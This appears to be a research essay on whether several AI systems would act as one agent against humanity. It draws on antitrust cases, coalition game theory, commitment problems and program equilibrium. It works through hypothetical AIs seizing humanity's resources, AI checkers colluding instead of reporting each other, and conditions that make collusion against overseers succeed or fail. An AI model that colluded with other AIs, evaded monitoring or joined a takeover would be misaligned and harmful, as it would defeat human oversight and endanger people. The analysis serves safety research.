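The planned seizure, with C at 15 and humanity offering A 5 units to change sides, shows how withholding works. Suppose A and B also both want an unclaimed mine, worth 3 units to B. A tells B it will take humanity's offer unless B gives up the mine. If A left, the seizure would fail and B would lose its 3.89-unit share, so B does better by giving up the mine.

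The AIs still attack humanity together, and humanity might never learn about the dispute. But A has used the agreement on humanity to win the dispute over resources, which the agreement didn't cover. C couldn't have made the same threat, because the other two can win without it.

If A had bound itself to the seizure, its threat would not be credible. But if only B can make the chips that A needs, B could still pressure A by refusing to sell them until A accepts a smaller share of the loot.

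Businesses have done similar things. In a 1984 opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court described an earlier case in which a group of film exhibitors used its monopoly in certain towns to make distributors give it favorable terms in other towns. The exhibitors used this method against distributors, but members of a coalition could use it against each other.

Links between matters can also protect an agreement. B might keep a promise about research because A would otherwise stop trading with it. But A can threaten to stop trading even when B has kept all its promises.

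### When two companies are one

Courts have long had to decide when cooperating businesses count as one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans contracts and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Both require at least two parties. Section 2 also covers firms acting alone, but only if they monopolize a market or threaten to. Whether two companies count as one can therefore determine whether Section 1 applies to an agreement between them.

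The film exhibitors came up in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), a case about whether a parent company could conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owned. Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing. A former Regal manager then set up a competing firm. After Copperweld sent a warning letter to the new firm's supplier, the supplier backed out of an order for a tubing mill, and the firm started nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired. The judge had told the jurors to consider, among other things, whether the two companies had separate managers, offices and bank accounts.

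The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three. It reasoned that Section 1 is stricter than Section 2 because an agreement between separate firms removes "independent centers of decisionmaking" from the market and suddenly increases the economic power directed toward one goal. An agreement between a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary has neither effect, because their interests are completely united. The Court compared them to a team of horses with a single driver. This holds even if the parent doesn't supervise the subsidiary closely, since it can take full control whenever the subsidiary fails to serve it. Separate incorporation doesn't change this. Regal had been a division of its previous owner for four years, and the Court saw no meaningful difference in how it operated once it became a subsidiary.

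The Court conceded that a single firm can restrain trade "to precisely the same extent" as two firms with the same combined market power. So its test is whether an agreement joins interests that were separate before, not how much it harms customers. This test is useful for judging whether A, B and C could stop acting together, but it helps little in judging how much damage they can do together.

### Football teams and hats

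A parent and its subsidiary are an easy case because the parent controls everything. The 32 teams of the National Football League are more like A, B and C. They have to cooperate to produce any football, but they have different owners and compete for fans and players.

In 1963 the teams set up a company to license their names and logos. In 2000 they voted to let it grant exclusive licenses, and it gave Reebok a ten-year license to make hats for all 32 teams. American Needle, which lost its license as a result, sued. The league replied that it and the teams were a single enterprise, "at least with respect to the conduct challenged". The appeals court accepted this limited claim. It thought a league could be one entity in some contexts and a joint venture in others, and that only one source of economic power controlled the promotion of NFL football.

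In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that the teams acted as a single entity when they licensed their trademarks jointly. Each team owned its own trademarks, so the Saints and the Colts were two possible suppliers to a hat maker. The teams could leave the joint arrangement, and some had tried to. Their shared interest in the league's success didn't make them one entity, since the members of any cartel share an interest in the cartel. Needing each other didn't make them one either. A nut is useless without a bolt, but an agreement between nut makers and bolt makers is still an agreement between separate firms. The Court left open whether the hat license was illegal, but required lower courts to judge it as an agreement between separate parties.

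The licensing company was harder to classify, because it had its own managers and the teams shared most of its revenue equally. But the teams controlled it, and each voted with its own profits in mind. In a brief in the case, the American Antitrust Institute (2009) had argued that a group counts as a single entity only if the people who control it have legal obligations and economic incentives to serve the whole. A council of delegates from A, B and C would fail this standard if each delegate voted for whatever suited the AI that sent it. The Court also remarked that a cartel generally works better under a single management, because its members are less likely to defect. A group of AIs with elaborate central management may therefore have built it because the members expected to be tempted to cheat.

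The federal government proposed a test that closely fits the problem of scope. Separate companies would count as one if they had effectively merged the relevant part of their operations, ending competition there, and if the restraint in dispute didn't significantly affect competition outside that part. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether this was the right test, but thought the teams would fail it anyway because they could go back to licensing their own trademarks at any time.

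Suppose A, B and C put all their weapons under one command. To pass the government's test, they would have to make sure no member could take its weapons back. They would also have to keep the joint command from affecting their competition over minerals and chips, and A's threat about the mine suggests this would be difficult.

### Several companies that others face as one

European law can treat separate firms as one even if they have not merged. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position by "one or more undertakings" (in practice, businesses). When several hold the position together, lawyers call it collective dominance.

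The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Compagnie Maritime Belge Transports v Commission* (2000) concerned Cewal, a group of shipping lines that sailed between the North Sea and the ports of Zaire and Angola. According to the European Commission, Cewal's members had tried to eliminate their main independent competitor, partly by matching or undercutting its prices on sailings around the same dates.

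The European Court of Justice held that legally independent firms can be dominant together if they act on a particular market "as a collective entity" toward competitors, trading partners and consumers. An agreement alone doesn't make them a collective entity, but carrying it out can if that links their conduct closely enough. Firms can also become a collective entity without any agreement. A court must decide whether such an entity exists before asking whether it is dominant and has abused its position.

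The shipping lines objected that conduct could be joint or unilateral but not both. The Court rejected their plea because the same practice can break both the rule against harmful agreements between firms and the rule against abuse of dominance. In effect, the lines could be several firms under one rule and a single entity under the other. The Commission had treated them separately when it set the original fines, which ranged from 100,000 to 9.6 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro), and four members paid nothing.

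This is closer to strategic equivalence than the American test is, because it specifies who is dealing with the group and on what market. It also allows for groups that have never made an agreement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) include a section on tacit coordination, in which firms align their conduct without an agreement. Its factors are whether the firms can reach common terms, whether they can monitor each other, whether they can credibly deter cheating, and whether competitors and customers are too weak to disrupt the arrangement. In the original example world, A, B and C might meet all of these conditions except the last, since humanity can disrupt the arrangement by winning over A.

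It can be hard to tell whether firms are coordinating or just happen to be doing the same thing. Marinova (2025), in *Collective Dominance Under Scrutiny*, argues that parallel behavior can count as evidence when it would be irrational for firms without joint market power. The same idea could be useful with AIs. If A, B and C each build weapons, that is weak evidence of coordination, because each might do so anyway. If C sends all its weapons to fight humanity and leaves its border with B undefended, C probably has some reason to think that B won't attack.

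Enforcement against collectively dominant firms under the European test has been rare, according to the Guidelines as reported in White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*.

### No court above the AIs

The comparison with companies fails because companies are subject to courts and governments. Copperweld controls Regal because the law upholds a shareholder's rights. If A "owned" C, it would control C only while it could force C to obey. A could do that with 40 units of power to C's 15, but if C doubled its power and humanity took its side, C and humanity together would match A.

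Cartels are a closer comparison because European law voids their agreements, so one member can't sue another for cheating. A shipping line that undercuts its cartel partners may start a price war, but the law still protects it from violence. An AI that outgrows its partners may start an armed conflict.

Judges can also rely on a narrow test because other rules cover cases it misses. In Copperweld, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that a company's original purchase of a subsidiary can always be challenged, and that the ban on monopolization applies afterwards. But nobody could review a merger between A and B.

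Competition law also assumes that rivalry between firms is usually good for their customers. Rivalry between AIs could mean an arms race, which might be worse for humanity than a cartel. Finding out that the AIs are separate decision-makers would help humanity judge whether it could break up their cooperation, but it would still have to decide whether doing so was a good idea.

### Is being a singleton all-or-nothing?

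If scope were all that mattered, being a singleton would be a matter of degree. A, B and C could start by agreeing not to attack each other, then add a joint policy on humanity, rules for new AIs and so on, and no single addition would obviously turn them into one agent.

But the number of matters covered is an unreliable test for a singleton. Bostrom considers his unobtrusive machine a singleton even though it enforces only a few background conditions. He adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies going within it, to reduce the risk of the whole civilization going bad at once. A narrow coalition and a permissive singleton could therefore leave the same matters open, but they would differ in what they could do if one of those matters became dangerous. If C's growth threatened the peace, Bostrom's machine could stop it. Under a pact that doesn't mention growth,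 A and B could stop C only by breaking the pact.

A group can be a de facto singleton for a narrow question, such as whether humanity would survive a war with it, even if its agreement covers little else. To be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, it must also be able to take control of any other matter that threatens the arrangement, as a parent company can with a subsidiary it usually leaves alone.

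That power can also be partial. Suppose A, B and C agree that any two of them may use force to stop the third from growing. A and B can easily enforce this against C while C has 15 or 30 units. B and C can enforce it against A, by 50 units to 40, only if humanity stays out. If A and B wait until C has more than 75 units, the agreement will still allow them to stop C, but they will no longer be strong enough.

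## Joint action against outsiders

An agreement with a narrow scope can still be the one that matters most to humanity, if what it covers is humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, argued in 2022 that superintelligent AIs would reach such an agreement more or less by default. He imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and thought the obvious outcome was that the 20 would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. His argument goes roughly like this:

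- The AIs all do better if they cooperate with each other than if they all fight.
- They can predict each other well enough, partly by reasoning about each other's code, to know who will keep a deal.
- Humans can't reliably work out what a superintelligence's code will make it do, so they can't be a party to the deal.
- Plans that rely on playing the AIs off against each other therefore stop working, and humans in effect face a single agent.

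The AIs don't need similar goals to act together against outsiders, as long as their goals aren't exact opposites. Yudkowsky applied this argument to plans in which one AI checks another's work. If neither AI wants what humans want, the checker may gain more from making a deal with the other AI than from reporting it, in which case the checker adds no safety.

### Rivals for the whole universe

In a 2022 post, the engineer Eric Drexler criticized the idea that AIs would inevitably collude. One commenter replied that the AIs wouldn't really gain by cooperating. If two AIs each want to rebuild the universe in their own way, their situation is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one gets, the other loses. On this view, the AIs would ally only while they had to, and the first one strong enough to overpower its partner would do so.

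Another commenter replied that rivalry isn't enough to make a game zero-sum. Suppose A and B each value controlling everything themselves at 1 and any other outcome at 0, including a universe that the other controls.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controls everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B controls everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are destroyed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is lower in the last row, so both want to avoid that outcome. Suppose humanity will have time to switch them both off unless they join forces. If they join forces and then flip a coin for the universe, each has an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0 if humanity switches them off. Both therefore prefer the coin flip, even though neither cares about the other's goals. A would accept even a one-in-ten chance of winning.

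A would be indifferent only if it disvalued B's success as much as it valued its own. If it valued B's control at −1, the coin flip would be worth 0 on average, the same as destruction. Two AIs with exactly opposite goals might meet this condition, for example if one wanted as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible. Yudkowsky accepted that at least one of them might have a reason to defect. But he doubted that anyone could build such a pair, because current training methods don't give people that much control over what an AI wants.

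The first commenter conceded the arithmetic but thought mutual destruction would almost never happen. Somebody wins nearly every war, and a war over the Earth would use up a trivial part of the universe's resources. This matters less than it seems to. If *d* is the probability that a fight between two equally strong AIs destroys both, each expects

$$\frac{1-d}{2}$$

from fighting and 1/2 from the coin flip, so the coin flip is better whenever *d* is above zero. Overconfidence is a bigger threat to the deal. Suppose *d* is 10%, and each AI believes it would win 60% of the fights that have a winner. Each then expects 0.54 from fighting, and no lottery can give both of them that much. If *d* were 20%, each would expect only 0.48 and would take the coin flip. So the AIs need to agree roughly on who would win, or else be sufficiently afraid of a war that nobody wins.

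The commenter made a better point about humanity, which could also join an alliance. It is then unclear why two AIs would gang up on humanity, rather than one AI and humanity ganging up on the other AI. The example world strengthens this worry, because A and C would much rather rob B than humanity. If A, B and C seize humanity's 10 units and share them in proportion to power, A gains 4.44 units and C gains 1.67. If A, C and humanity instead seize B's 35 units and share them by the same rule, A gains about 21.5, C about 8.1 and humanity about 5.4.

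A war against B would also destroy more than a war against humanity, so the real difference would be smaller. Still, that the AIs gain from cooperating doesn't determine who cooperates with whom. Yudkowsky compares a world where all the AIs cooperate with one where they all fight. He needs his claims about who can trust whom to rule out the worlds where some of them side with humanity.

### Whether the AIs can trust each other

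The AIs don't need to be certain that the others will keep their word. Suppose A gains 4.44 units from the seizure if B and C keep theirs, and loses all 40 of its own units if they turn on it. A should then join if it is more than 90% sure that they will keep their word. Yudkowsky's AIs reason this way. Each simulates a range of minds the others might have, and cooperates if enough of those minds would cooperate back.

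Drexler considered AIs that answer questions and check each other's answers. He listed conditions that make it harder for them to collude: there are many AIs with different designs and objectives, little information passes between them, each makes a single decision rather than a long series, and they don't share knowledge about their situation. Collusion is especially fragile when one defector can ruin it, as when a single honest critic exposes a false answer. Drexler thought engineers would often want these conditions anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics lead to better answers. He claimed only that some arrangements of this kind can reliably prevent collusion, so an example of another that fails would not refute him.

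Yudkowsky restated his argument in the comments. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach would require something like a theorem, and that general remarks about smart entities fell well short of one. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be no theorem, because the claim isn't true of every possible set of AIs. Some possible set of 20 superintelligences includes one that would defect against the rest, though its defection might not help humanity, and another possible set would cooperate with everybody, including humans. He cared about which AIs people could actually produce with present methods before it was too late.

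He was also willing to believe that weaker AIs would fail to cooperate with each other, but doubted that they could protect the world from stronger ones built six months later. Drexler thought they could, because with their help in planning and engineering, people could build strong defenses before any dangerous AI had the resources to attack.

So Yudkowsky's claim about trust is a forecast about the AIs people are likely to build, and evidence about real systems could support or weaken it. One commenter doubted that Drexler's conditions would hold in practice, because copies of the same AI may have no reason to betray each other, large language models learn from much of the same text, and companies will connect their models to the internet, where communication is hard to limit. Drexler replied that these are problems for some arrangements and that designers can choose others, for example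 by counting all copies of an AI as one source of information.

Both men could be right about the cases they had in mind. The situation of A, B and C is nearly the opposite of Drexler's, since there are only three of them and they can talk freely, make repeated deals and see exactly what is at stake. Defection also does less damage to an alliance at war than to a shared lie. Suppose 20 AIs share the 90 units equally, with 4.5 each, against humanity's 10. If they are all lying about something, one honest AI could give them away. But if they attack, nine of them have to change sides for humanity's side to win, by 50.5 to 49.5. If only eight do, humanity's side loses by 54 to 46.

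### Leaving humanity out of the deal

Yudkowsky excludes humans because he thinks they can't predict superintelligences well enough to know which of their promises to believe. He added that if humans could, they wouldn't need several AIs, because they could make a deal with one or build one they knew would cooperate.

Humanity's offer of 5 units to A shows both the strength of this reasoning and a gap in it. If humanity pays in advance, A can take the 5 units and then help seize the other 5, for a total gain of more than 7. Humanity can't tell what A intends, so paying first would be foolish. But it could promise to pay after A has helped hold B and C to a stalemate. Humanity would then only need to observe what A does, and A could collect by force if humanity didn't pay. A would still have its reason to keep humanity around, as a counterweight to B and C.

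This arrangement works only if A hasn't already bound itself to its partners. A must also have rivals, because a single AI with 90 units would take everything. Nobody has to understand anybody's code, so having several AIs can give humanity something it couldn't get from a single AI whose mind it understood no better.

With 20 equal AIs, the deal is much harder to arrange. Each AI's share of the loot is half a unit, so humanity could offer nine of them 0.6 each and give up only 5.4 of its 10 units, about as little as before. But an AI that accepts will be on the losing side unless at least eight others accept too, so each should accept only if it expects that many to. Humanity would have to arrange nine deals at once with parties it can't predict, while the other AIs, which presumably can predict them, try to stop it.

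Some people hope to rely on institutions where prediction fails. If AIs become more capable slowly, they will spend years working under human laws, and those laws might remain the natural basis for cooperation even after the AIs are stronger than people. The usual reply is that the AIs could agree on new laws once they no longer needed human consent. Obeying property law while humans can enforce it doesn't show what an AI would do once they can't. This reply is persuasive if the AIs can change the rules all at once, but weaker if each AI owns property that depends on the old rules and fears what the others would do during the change.

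### Trading with an alliance

Humans might also keep a place in the world because AIs want to trade with them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* bases this hope on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. In its example, an AI wants to find prime numbers and is better than humans at every task, but is short of computing power. Using chips to pilot a robot leaves fewer to search for primes, so the AI may do better to pay a human to do the robot's work, even if the human is slower.

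This is a reason to deal with humans, but the AIs can still do so as a bloc. If A, B and C agree on a single wage, humans can't get better pay by switching among them. The AIs might also weigh trading with humans against taking what they want.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) works out how much rivalry matters in that case. Thompson considers an AI that wants zinc that humans own, cares nothing for their welfare, and is too strong for them to punish. Equally strong AIs control nearby territory, and humans can move some of their production there. The AI can either steal everything now or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay.

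Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it steals, *s* what it gets in each later year after stealing, and *T* what it gets each year by skimming. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. The AI skims if

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

For example, let *S* be 10, *T* be 6 and δ be 0.7. If people leave after a theft and *s* falls to 2, skimming is worth 20 and stealing about 14.7, so the AI skims.

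If the AIs collude, people have no other AI to turn to and face what Thompson calls "a true monopolist". The same inequality applies, with a tax in place of skimming, but *s* now depends on how much less people produce after losing everything. If they still produce enough for the AI to take 5 a year, stealing is worth about 21.7, and the AI steals. A more patient AI, with δ at 0.9, would still prefer the tax. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and concludes that even a monopolist would probably leave people enough to keep them productive.

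In this model, colluding AIs are strategically equivalent to one AI far stronger than its rivals, because people can't leave in either case. The equivalence covers only how much the AIs take. The reassuring part of the conclusion depends on people producing something that the AIs can't get with fewer resources by replacing them. If a machine could produce more zinc than a person does with the land and energy that keep the person alive, a patient AI has no reason to keep the person.

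In this model, disunity among AIs can be worse for humans. If many AIs have only a weak claim to what people own, each may get just one chance to take it, and none has a reason to take less now so that there is more to take next year. People would then produce only what they need to survive, unless an AI paid them in advance. Thompson considers this worse for humanity than rule by a monopolist, so an alliance that stopped its members from looting could be an improvement.

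### When some of the AIs are on humanity's side

The cases so far have assumed that none of the AIs cares about people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several AIs are safer than one partly because some of them might care. They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about 10% of them will advocate for humanity. Even if most AIs are hostile or indifferent, humans might have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

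Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that AIs might fight long wars and that humans might die as bystanders. They still tentatively favor having several AIs.

In an example of how joint action affects this argument, A, B and C each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, and aligned AIs always defend humanity. The unaligned AIs might attack one at a time or all together.

| Aligned AIs | Probability | If the others attack separately | If the others attack together |
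|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | Humanity loses | Humanity loses, 10 to 90 |
| Only C | 8.1% | Humanity loses to A, 25 to 40 | Humanity loses, 25 to 75 |
| Only B | 8.1% | Humanity is safe: 45 beats A's 40 | Humanity loses, 45 to 55 |
| Only A | 8.1% | Humanity is safe: 50 beats B's 35 | Stalemate, 50 to 50 |
| Two or three | 2.8% | Humanity is safe | Humanity is safe |

If the unaligned AIs attack separately, humanity is safe 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as with a single AI. If they attack together, humanity is safe only 2.8% of the time and in a stalemate another 8.1%.

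If the unaligned AIs act jointly, the premise that an advocate or a place in a coalition is enough to decide the outcome no longer holds. The premise that humanity will probably have advocates still holds, and is more likely to be true the more AIs there are. With 20 AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 88%. But if those 20 are equally strong and the unaligned ones attack together, humanity needs nine on its side to win, which has a chance of about 1 in 17,000. The law of large numbers, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on, then works against humanity, because it makes an aligned minority nearly certain to stay a minority.

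The chances might not be independent either. Companies that train their AIs in similar ways could make similar mistakes. In the extreme case, either all the AIs are aligned or none are, so having more of them doesn't change the odds.

Aligned AIs could do better than the table suggests if they found each other early. The commenter who raised the zero-sum objection pointed out that tools for inspecting another AI's goals would help aligned AIs too. They could form a bloc, and other AIs might join it for protection. He compared this to the democracies that won the Second World War as allies. Someone replied that the Soviet Union was responsible for much of the victory in Europe. With that correction, the example shows that a coalition can include members with very different values. This helps humanity if it needs unaligned partners, but leaves humanity dependent on them afterwards.

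Partly aligned AIs might also help humans from inside an alliance. Suppose one AI wants to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wants to preserve them and increase that capacity. The natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave their capacity for pleasure unchanged, which is better for them than what either AI wanted. This works only if the AIs that care about humans have enough influence in the alliance to get a compromise.

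The more recent *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge 2026) gives other reasons for hope. Millidge thinks several AIs are more likely than one to end up with power, because rivals start close together and more intelligence brings diminishing returns. Millidge also expects AIs to form coalitions against any AI that threatens to dominate. In the example world, B, C and humanity could stop A. But B and C together have 50 units to A's 40, so they need only keep humanity from helping A, and they don't have to let humanity share in the victory. A balance of power that protects the AIs therefore protects humanity only while one of them needs its help.

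In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He agrees with them that superintelligent AI could well cause human extinction, but not that it almost certainly would, partly because people might be able to design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. An AI like that would presumably hesitate to join a pact against people it hadn't consulted, however much it stood to gain. But if only one of the three AIs were humble, and it was B or C, the other two could still carry out the seizure.

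### One front, separate interests

An alliance of AIs could look to humanity the way a town looks to a wild animal that wanders in. The townspeople disagree about politics and religion, but their disagreements don't help the animal, because it can't make any of them an offer. If A, B and C bind themselves to one policy and refuse all separate deals, humanity's offer of 5 units to A fails just as it would against a single AI. Such an alliance passes the outsider test for as long as it holds.

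An alliance passes the test only if its members can neither change sides nor sell their votes to outsiders. Suppose the three AIs may not fight for humanity, but every seizure needs all three votes, and each AI can vote as it likes. Humanity can then offer C 2 units to veto the seizure. C would get only 1.67 units from the seizure, so it accepts, and humanity keeps 8 of its 10 units. C's vote can block the seizure under this rule, even though its help was worthless in a war.

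Members can fight each other and still pass this test. European colonial powers fought each other repeatedly, yet still reached settlements that excluded their former native allies. Suppose A and B each lose 20 units in a fight over a mine but keep their promise to deal with humanity together. The three AIs still have 50 units against humanity's 10. Humanity does no better than it would against a single AI, so the group passes this test, but it fails the conflict-cost test because a single AI wouldn't have wasted 40 units fighting itself.

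The alliance can also fail the single-aim test. Suppose A wants humanity's chip factories, B wants its land, and C wants only to prevent anyone from switching it off. All three support the seizure. An observer who saw them take one chip factory after another might conclude that the alliance wanted chips, and advise humanity to hand over the rest. A single AI that wanted only chips would then stop, but the alliance would continue, because B would still want the land and someone might still be able to switch C off. The observer could instead describe the alliance as one agent that wants chips, land and safety, but would have to revise how much that agent wants each one whenever bargaining power shifted among A, B and C.

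## Whether a coalition lasts: binding and self-enforcing agreements

An alliance that refuses all separate deals passes the outsider test only while the alliance lasts. A, B and C could turn on each other even if no outsider offered them anything.

### Any two can rob the third

Suppose for now that humanity is not involved, and A, B and C have to divide their 90 units among themselves. They start with 40, 35 and 15. Any two of them are stronger than the third and can take everything. B and C could agree to rob A, with B getting 55 units and C getting 35. Before they attack, A can offer C 45 units to rob B instead, keeping the other 45. B can then offer A 50 units to rob C, keeping 40. C can offer B 45 to go back to robbing A, and the offers can continue like this without end.

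Game theorists describe this situation with a concept called the core. A division is in the core if no group of members could leave, take what it can win by itself, and make all of its own members better off. Here each pair can win 90 units, so a division is safe only if every pair already has that much between them:

$$x_A + x_B \ge 90, \quad x_A + x_C \ge 90, \quad x_B + x_C \ge 90$$

Adding the three inequalities gives a total of at least 135 for the three AIs, but there are only 90 units. So the core is empty, and for any division there is some pair that can overturn it.

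This can change when fighting destroys resources. If a fight would destroy 30 of the 90 units, a pair could win only 60, and an even split of 30 each would be in the core. The AIs' current holdings would still be outside the core, because B and C have only 50 units between them and could win 60. They would gain from robbing A unless the fight destroyed at least 40 units.

An alliance can last even when the core is empty. Once B and C have robbed A, B might rob C, so C has a reason to refuse the plan. The core leaves out this risk because its definition lets members who leave together make binding promises to each other. If nobody can make binding promises, leaving is riskier, and an alliance might last because its members don't trust each other.

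### Which coalition survives without promises

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; revised version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2008) shows when that happens. Its model is meant for governments such as juntas, where no court can hold the members to a bargain. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of a coalition's power can permanently expel the rest. Each member wants to be in the coalition that ends up ruling and to have as large a share of its power as possible.

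A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to throw out the others and self-enforcing itself. This sounds circular, but one can work upward from the smallest case:

- A lone agent is self-enforcing, because it has nobody to throw out.
- A pair isn't, unless its members are exactly equal, because the stronger can throw out the weaker.
- Three agents can be, as long as none of them outweighs the other two combined. Two of them could throw out the third, but the weaker of the two would be next, so it refuses.

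This is why Acemoglu and colleagues expect juntas of three to be more common than juntas of two.

Let γ(*X*) be the total power of a group *X*, let *N* be everyone, and let *M*(*N*) be the set of smaller groups that are self-enforcing and have more than half of everyone's power. The ruling coalition is then

$$\varphi(N) = \underset{X \,\in\, M(N)\, \cup\, \{N\}}{\arg\min}\ \gamma(X)$$

The group that rules is the weakest one that can both win and hold together, because each of its members has a larger share than it would in a stronger group. If there is no such group, everyone stays.

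In the example world, with humanity back at 10 units, a group needs more than 50 units to win. These are the groups that have enough:

| Group | Power | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 55 | No, A would throw out C |
| B, C and humanity | 60 | No, B's 35 beats the others' 25 |
| A, C and humanity | 65 | No, A's 40 beats the others' 25 |
| A and B | 75 | No, A would throw out B |
| A, B and humanity | 85 | Yes, A's 40 loses to the others' 45 |
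| A, B and C | 90 | Yes, A's 40 loses to the others' 50 |
| All four | 100 | No, either of the two groups above could throw out the fourth |

Two groups can each win and stay together. The weaker one, made up of A, B and humanity, eliminates C. A and B both prefer humanity to C as a partner because humanity is weaker and so takes a smaller share of the power. A gets 47% of the power in this coalition and would get 44% in an alliance of the three AIs.

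Humanity's safety then doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, because B and humanity protect each other. If B helped A rob humanity, B would be left to face A alone and would lose by 35 to 40.

### How fragile humanity's place is

If humanity has only 3 units, it can't do this job. B and humanity together have 38 units, so A could throw out both of them, and B is better off with C. The rule now selects the three AIs and eliminates humanity. Humanity needs at least 5 units to be worth keeping, but having more power isn't always better:

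| Humanity's power | Ruling coalition | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B and C | Humanity |
| 10 | A, B and humanity | C |
| 17 | A, B and C | Humanity |
| 22 | B, C and humanity | A |

At 17 units, humanity is stronger than C, so A and B would rather share with C than with humanity. At 22 units, humanity is strong enough to form a lasting coalition with B and C, and A, the strongest AI, loses everything.

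Humanity could also ruin its position by giving power away. If it gave A the 5 units discussed earlier, A would have 45 units, more than B and humanity combined, and the rule would select the three AIs. The same would happen if all three AIs more than doubled their power while humanity stayed at 10, because A would again outweigh B and humanity combined.

So without commitment, the winners and losers need not divide into AIs and humans. Yudkowsky's prediction that the AIs will leave humanity out depends on their being able to trust each other. If they can't, they may prefer a weak partner to a strong one. But being human is no advantage in itself in the model. If there are 20 AIs of nearly equal power and no humans, 15 of them eliminate the other 5, because coalitions of nearly equal members are self-enforcing only at sizes 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

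The prediction for the example world also depends on strong assumptions: that everyone knows exactly how much power everyone has and reasons perfectly about what will happen after each betrayal, that humanity acts as one player, that nobody grows, and that the winners don't use what they capture to upset the balance among themselves. If A, B and humanity divided C's 15 units in proportion to power, the coalition would still hold. But if A took more than 10 of them, it would have more than half of all the power and wouldn't need partners. A single misjudgment by B of A's strength would be enough for B and humanity to lose everything.

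### What a binding promise would change

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave a general explanation for why rational parties fight wars that leave both worse off. They may disagree about who would win, like the overconfident AIs that turned down the coin flip, or one side may be unable to credibly promise to respect a peaceful division later. The second cause, called a commitment problem, is likely when the balance of power is shifting, as it was when C doubled its power.

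For example, suppose B and C will receive 50 units of resources this year and another 50 next year, and have to decide how to share them. If they fight, each loses 5 units and the winner takes everything still to come. B would win a war this year with probability 0.9, but next year with probability only 0.4, because C is growing.

War this year is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 units to B and 5 to C. Both would prefer to split the 100 units 90 to 10. But next year C could get 0.6 × 50 − 5 = 25 units by fighting, so it will demand at least that much. Even if C gives B everything this year, B can expect at most 50 + 25 = 75 units from peace. B therefore attacks now, although C would accept 10 units if it could convince B that it wouldn't demand more next year.

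In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's account to conflicts between AIs and humans, and expects commitment problems to be unusually severe because AI capabilities can jump suddenly and AIs may improve themselves. Both reasons apply just as well to deals between two AIs. Goldstein also worries that wars between AIs and humans would be harder to limit, because countries limit their wars partly by sparing things both sides have, such as cities and civilians, and an AI may have neither. This worry applies less to two AIs, which might find it easier to agree on limits with each other than with humans. If so, B would have a reason to prefer C as a partner, and Acemoglu and colleagues' model omits that reason.

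Binding promises would solve the commitment problem, but they wouldn't necessarily keep all three AIs together. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, pairs fail only because the stronger member can't promise to spare the weaker one. If A could make that promise, A and C would combine their 55 units against the other 45 and eliminate B along with humanity. Sharing in proportion to power, A would get 73% and C 27%, more than either would get in any other winning group.

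If the members could also bargain over their shares, B could outbid C, and the endless cycle of offers would start again. A binding agreement ends the cycle only for those who sign it. If A, B and C all sign before any two of them make a separate pact, their alliance is as secure as a single AI, but if A and C sign first, the alliance of three does not form.

### Programs that read each other

No court can enforce the promises A, B and C make to each other, so something else has to make them binding. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described one possibility, in which each player submits a program that chooses its action, and each program can read the others' code. The players are in a program equilibrium if none of them would gain by replacing its own program while the others keep theirs.

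The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both ordinarily defect, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. With commonly used payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and both players get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Neither player has to trust the other, because the programs carry out the threat to defect automatically.

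This program would defect against a copy of itself with one variable renamed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that look for proofs about each other's behavior instead of comparing text. One of them defects unless it finds a proof, within some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Earlier researchers had shown that if the maximum length is large enough, two copies of this program both find the proof and cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other.

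Duclaux and colleagues settled what happens when this cautious program plays against a trusting one, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. In their proof system, the trusting program never finds such a proof, however long the two search, so it always cooperates while the cautious program always defects. An AI that cooperates whenever it can't work out what its partners will do could lose in the same way.

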